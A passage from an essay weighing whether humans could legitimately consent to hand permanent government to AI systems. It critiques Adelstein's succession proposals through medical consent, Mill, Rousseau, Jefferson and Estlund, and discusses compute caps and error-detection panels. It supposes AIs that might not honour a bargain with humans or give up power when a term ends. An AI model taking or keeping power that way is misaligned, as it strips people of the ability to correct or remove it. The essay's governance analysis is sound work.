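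People could also avoid disenfranchising digital minds by not creating so many, since nobody loses a vote by never existing. Adelstein could answer that somebody will create them eventually. The digital minds would then need legal protection and some political voice, but giving each of them a vote would be dangerous when their owners could make copies. A commenter on Forethought's website argues that states and companies can rewrite the AIs they own, so powerful people would create large numbers of digital voters to support them. Adelstein answers that AIs under a company's control would presumably not be virtuous. The commenter replies that an owner could make its AIs virtuous to win them the vote and then take control of them. Adelstein's answer makes the plan safe only by definition. For as long as the AIs ruled, officials would still have to make sure that nobody had kept a way to alter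 them.

Adelstein also proposes a bargain in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. He thinks most people care little about distant galaxies, which would take a very long time to reach. This is much more attractive than the plan in the referendum on AI rule, because people would still govern themselves on Earth. But humans would have no way to enforce the bargain once AIs controlled nearly everything else, so they would keep the solar system only as long as the AIs honoured the agreement. Virtuous AIs presumably would, but the bargain would not protect people if the AIs turned out not to be virtuous.

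Finally, Adelstein suggests that taking part in decisions may matter only because of its results. He points out that children cannot vote, that nobody thinks the public must have a say in which cancer treatments researchers develop, and that citizens already hand power to elected representatives. Each comparison leaves out something that protects people. Children grow up and get the vote, patients can refuse a treatment, and representatives have to live under the laws they pass and can be voted out at the next election.

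The power to dismiss rulers matters even if only results count. In reply to a reader on Forethought's website, Adelstein says that in large countries democracy is better than dictatorship mainly because democracies are more accountable and treat their citizens better. If accountability is one reason they treat people better, ending it removes a cause of good results. He expects the difference to matter less among AIs. That could be true of AIs that behave well without fear of losing office, but voters would then depend entirely on the people who designed them.

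Adelstein says that an early handover should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. If the AIs obeyed a vote they thought mistaken, the comparison with representatives would largely hold. He also asks why giving AIs power that might return to humans should be riskier than leaving humans with power that might pass to AIs. One reason is that power passes more easily from a weaker party to a stronger one than back again.

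Adelstein opposes a permanent human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The beginner would certainly make Carlsen lose more games, but the two agree on what counts as winning, whereas a voter might veto an AI's plan because she disagrees with its goal. Adelstein's better argument is that people would block changes they ought to accept. If an AI called for drastic action to reduce the suffering of wild animals, he expects that people would ignore it, just as many people who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. Any human veto has this drawback, and in this example it would leave the animals to suffer.

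Even good results might not make people accept AI rule. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* notes that social media gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public questioned why a few companies should set the rules. People might resist a benevolent AI for the same reason, and a government that had to suppress them would produce worse results than Adelstein expects.

### Asking for strong public buy-in

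The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed safely and controllably. The Statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with public figures from the left and the right. Teachers' and actors' unions, Christian leaders and progressive campaigners have since endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI.

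The Future of Life Institute's launch press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, criticizes companies for proceeding without "broad public consent". The Statement's standard of buy-in is weaker than consent, because people can support something without knowing what it involves. The Statement also does not define how much support counts as strong or which countries' citizens must give it. But its two conditions separate the question of whether superintelligence would be safe from the question of whether people want it, and people might not want it even if it were safe.

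Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had argued for public agreement two years earlier. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) said that humanity should not develop superhuman general-purpose AI, "Not now, perhaps not ever." People could choose to go further later, with strong safety guarantees and "after a meaningful global dialogue". The longer 2025 version, retitled *Keep the Future Human*, allows that people might one day decide that "running the world is better left to the machines". They would first have to convince themselves that the machines would do a better job and treat them well, and the decision should follow an inclusive global discussion. Aguirre and Adelstein therefore both accept that AI might rule one day, but they disagree about whether good decisions could be enough without public agreement.

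The best evidence of what the public wants comes from the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of 2,000 adults felt superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation, and only 5 percent supported the status quo, which the Institute calls "fast, unregulated development". The survey ran online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, according to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette. The firm weighted the answers to match the national population and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

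The 64 percent probably includes both people who would welcome superhuman AI once it was safe and people who would never want it, so the figure does not measure opposition to succession. The Institute also had an interest in the result, since it organised the Statement. YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo later that October. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that most expected AI to surpass ordinary people's abilities. But expecting this is different from accepting it, and Americans are only about 4 percent of the people a succession decision would bind.

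### What informed consent would require

Medicine has the most developed account of what makes consent valid. A doctor must disclose what a treatment involves, its serious risks and the alternatives. The patient must understand this and choose without coercion or manipulation.

A British case shows why experts should disclose risks even when they mean well. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention it, because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. By the same standard, the enhanced woman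 could not leave out a danger of AI rule because she expected voters to overreact to it.

Adelstein's plan makes disclosure harder, because he wants AIs whose values change as they reflect. Nobody could tell voters what such AIs would value in a hundred years. Voters could agree only to a way of making decisions, without knowing what the decisions would be. People do something similar when they volunteer for the first trial of a drug whose effects nobody knows, but they may leave the trial at any time.

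Understanding is easier to test. Doctors sometimes ask patients to explain a treatment back to them. Before a referendum on permanent AI rule, a government could similarly ask a random sample of voters whether anyone could remove the AI government and what would happen to a town that disobeyed it. Suppose 54 percent then voted yes, but a quarter of those yes voters wrongly believed they could reverse the decision. Only 40.5 percent of voters would have knowingly chosen permanent AI rule, fewer than the 46 percent who rejected it.

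A choice may not be voluntary if the alternative has become unbearable. Aguirre argues that competition will push companies and armies to give AI more and more control, for fear of falling behind, until humans do little more than click "yes, go ahead". If hospitals and food supplies already depended on AI systems, a no vote might endanger lives. He also warns that a system far more powerful than the person it advises might have given her equally compelling reasons for a different decision.

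A majority of patients also cannot consent on behalf of the rest. If 54 out of 100 patients agree to an operation, the surgeon still may not operate on the other 46. Politics cannot usually work this way, because many laws have to apply to everyone. But a government that justifies AI rule by comparing it to an operation should at least look for ways to let people opt out.

### Giving away the power to choose again

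Consent can be valid even when the consequences can't be undone. People agree to sterilisation and donate kidneys to strangers. But a donor who regrets the operation can still make decisions about the rest of her life. After a permanent handover, people could no longer use politics to deal with any of its consequences.

Mill considered a similar choice in *On Liberty*, where he argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and that this choice would end it. He concluded that the principle of freedom does not require that a person be "free not to be free".

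People under AI rule might keep their jobs, religions and families and lose only their share in government, whereas a slave loses control over her daily life. A reader on Forethought's website points out that most people already have little political power, and that they might live freer lives under a benevolent AI. They might, but those freedoms would depend on the AI remaining benevolent, and people would have no political means of recovering any that it took away.

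The philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought a free society would let an adult sell himself into slavery. Even if Nozick was right, his argument does not justify the referendum, because he was defending a person's right to give up his own freedom, and the 54 percent would also be giving up the freedom of the other 46 percent.

Mill also cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. A state could apply the same rule to AI government by handing over power for ten years, after which human government would return unless voters renewed the arrangement. Voters could then judge the AI's record before deciding whether to renew. The arrangement would work only if enough people still knew how to govern and the AI gave up power when its term ended.

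### People nobody can ask

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. The referendum would, in a similar sense, give away children on a large scale. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, 1.3 billion people would be born in the ten years between the vote and the AI government taking over. None of them would have voted, nor would anyone who was a child on polling day.

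Thomas Jefferson worried about the same problem in a letter to James Madison in 1789. Using tables of life expectancy, he calculated that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation would rule the next. Few countries have adopted anything like this. Permanently handing decisions to AI systems would bind every later generation.

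Parents usually make medical decisions for a child who is too young to consent, but English courts have treated sterilisation for non-medical reasons as a decision that parents cannot make alone. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", which adults violate by closing off choices that children should make for themselves when they grow up. If future people have the same right, present voters may hold their political power in trust for them and have no right to give it away.

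Adelstein could reply that future people cannot consent to human government either. If an AI would have cured a disease, the people who died of it after the public voted no would never have agreed to the delay. That is a good reason not to treat voting no as harmless. But the survivors could still reconsider, which people born under permanent AI rule could not do.

### When refusing would be wrong

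Estlund's idea of normative consent might seem to bind people who refuse a handover. In one of his examples, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger says he does not accept her authority. Estlund argues that it is wrong for him to refuse her authority, so his refusal has no effect and he has a duty to do as she says.

A supporter of AI rule could similarly argue that voters have no right to refuse it if vast numbers of digital minds will suffer without it. But the passenger can see the injured people and why somebody has to take charge, and the attendant's authority ends with the emergency. The argument for AI rule depends on a forecast and a disputed theory of population ethics, and the authority it defends would never end.

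Estlund's own qualified acceptability requirement would probably rule it out too, because reasonable people can reject both the forecast and the theory. Normative consent might more plausibly support temporary AI authority in an emergency everyone could recognise, such as a pandemic in which an AI system was much better than officials at sending vaccines where they were needed.

### Authority, coercion and the choice of values

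Before any decisions are handed to AI systems, somebody has to decide which values those systems follow. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) asks why the public should have a say in this instead of leaving it to experts in ethics. Reasonable people disagree about what is right and about whether there is a single right answer, so nobody can justify a choice of values by proving it correct. Supporters of public input hope that a democratic procedure can justify it instead.

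Steingrüber and Baum consider whether the public needs a say because AI might exercise authority over people or because it might coerce them. A self-driving car that will not go above a certain speed exercises no authority, because it gives its passenger no orders, but it restricts what he can do by driving more slowly than he wants. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing problem with AI, and that the people who chose the system's values are responsible for it.

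Whether such a system coerces anyone depends on whether people can easily use something else. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its user can choose another assistant or go to the shop. She is no more coerced than a customer whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But if everyone had to shop through that assistant, its values would determine what she could eat. Experts could therefore choose an AI's values without coercing anyone, as long as people could easily switch to a system with different values.

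A permanent AI government would issue and enforce commands, and nobody could switch to another government. The case for public consent is therefore much stronger for such a government than for an ordinary assistant.

Steingrüber and Baum doubt, however, that a democratic procedure can always supply the missing justification. Someone has to choose its rules, and reasonable people may reject those too. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on values too vague to guide an AI, leaving developers to fill in the rest. A yes-or-no referendum has this second problem in an extreme form, since voters could approve AI rule without deciding anything about how the AI should treat them.

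Experts might instead use a method for acting under moral uncertainty. MacAskill, Ord and Krister Bykvist propose weighting an option's value under each moral theory by the probability that the theory is correct. Suppose a voter is 90 percent confident in a theory on which AI rule is worth −50 compared with human government, and 10 percent confident in one on which it is worth 1,000. The weighted total is 55 (−45 + 100), so under this method she should choose AI rule, although she thinks it would probably be bad. Many people would reasonably refuse to let one unlikely theory outweigh everything else because the values it assigns are so large.

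Steingrüber and Baum conclude that expert judgement and public input may each be insufficient alone, and suggest combining them. They also suggest preventing any one AI, or any set of AIs with the same values, from becoming unavoidable.

### Keeping the gap small enough to judge

Most of these difficulties grow with the gap between AI systems and the people judging them, so another approach is to limit the gap. Aguirre proposes limiting computing power, because companies need huge numbers of specialised chips that governments can count. The 2025 version of his essay gives example caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. An international agency would agree the caps with its member countries, which would enforce them by law.

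Operations are fairly easy to count, but they are an indirect measure of whether voters can still judge an AI's arguments. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, an unchanged cap would in five years allow a model as capable as one that needs almost 100 times as much computing today. The agency could lower the caps, or raise them if it judged that safe.

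In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In a *Statement* (2026), Aguirre welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said practical solutions were urgently needed. Caps on computing would be one such solution, but in his example an agency and its member governments decide when to raise them. Citizens would need a say too, since a higher cap could leave them unable to judge the systems that advise them.

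How well citizens can judge what an AI tells them would be a more direct measure than computing power. Before a company released a more capable system, independent examiners could give panels of ordinary people arguments from the new system, with serious errors planted in half of them. The panels could use older AI systems that people already had good reason to trust. If they caught 90 percent of the errors in the current system's arguments but only 60 percent in the new one's, the company would have to delay the release. A low score would be a clear reason not to let the new system advise voters on a decision they could never reverse, but a high score would not prove that people could catch every mistake, because examiners could plant only errors that they understood themselves.
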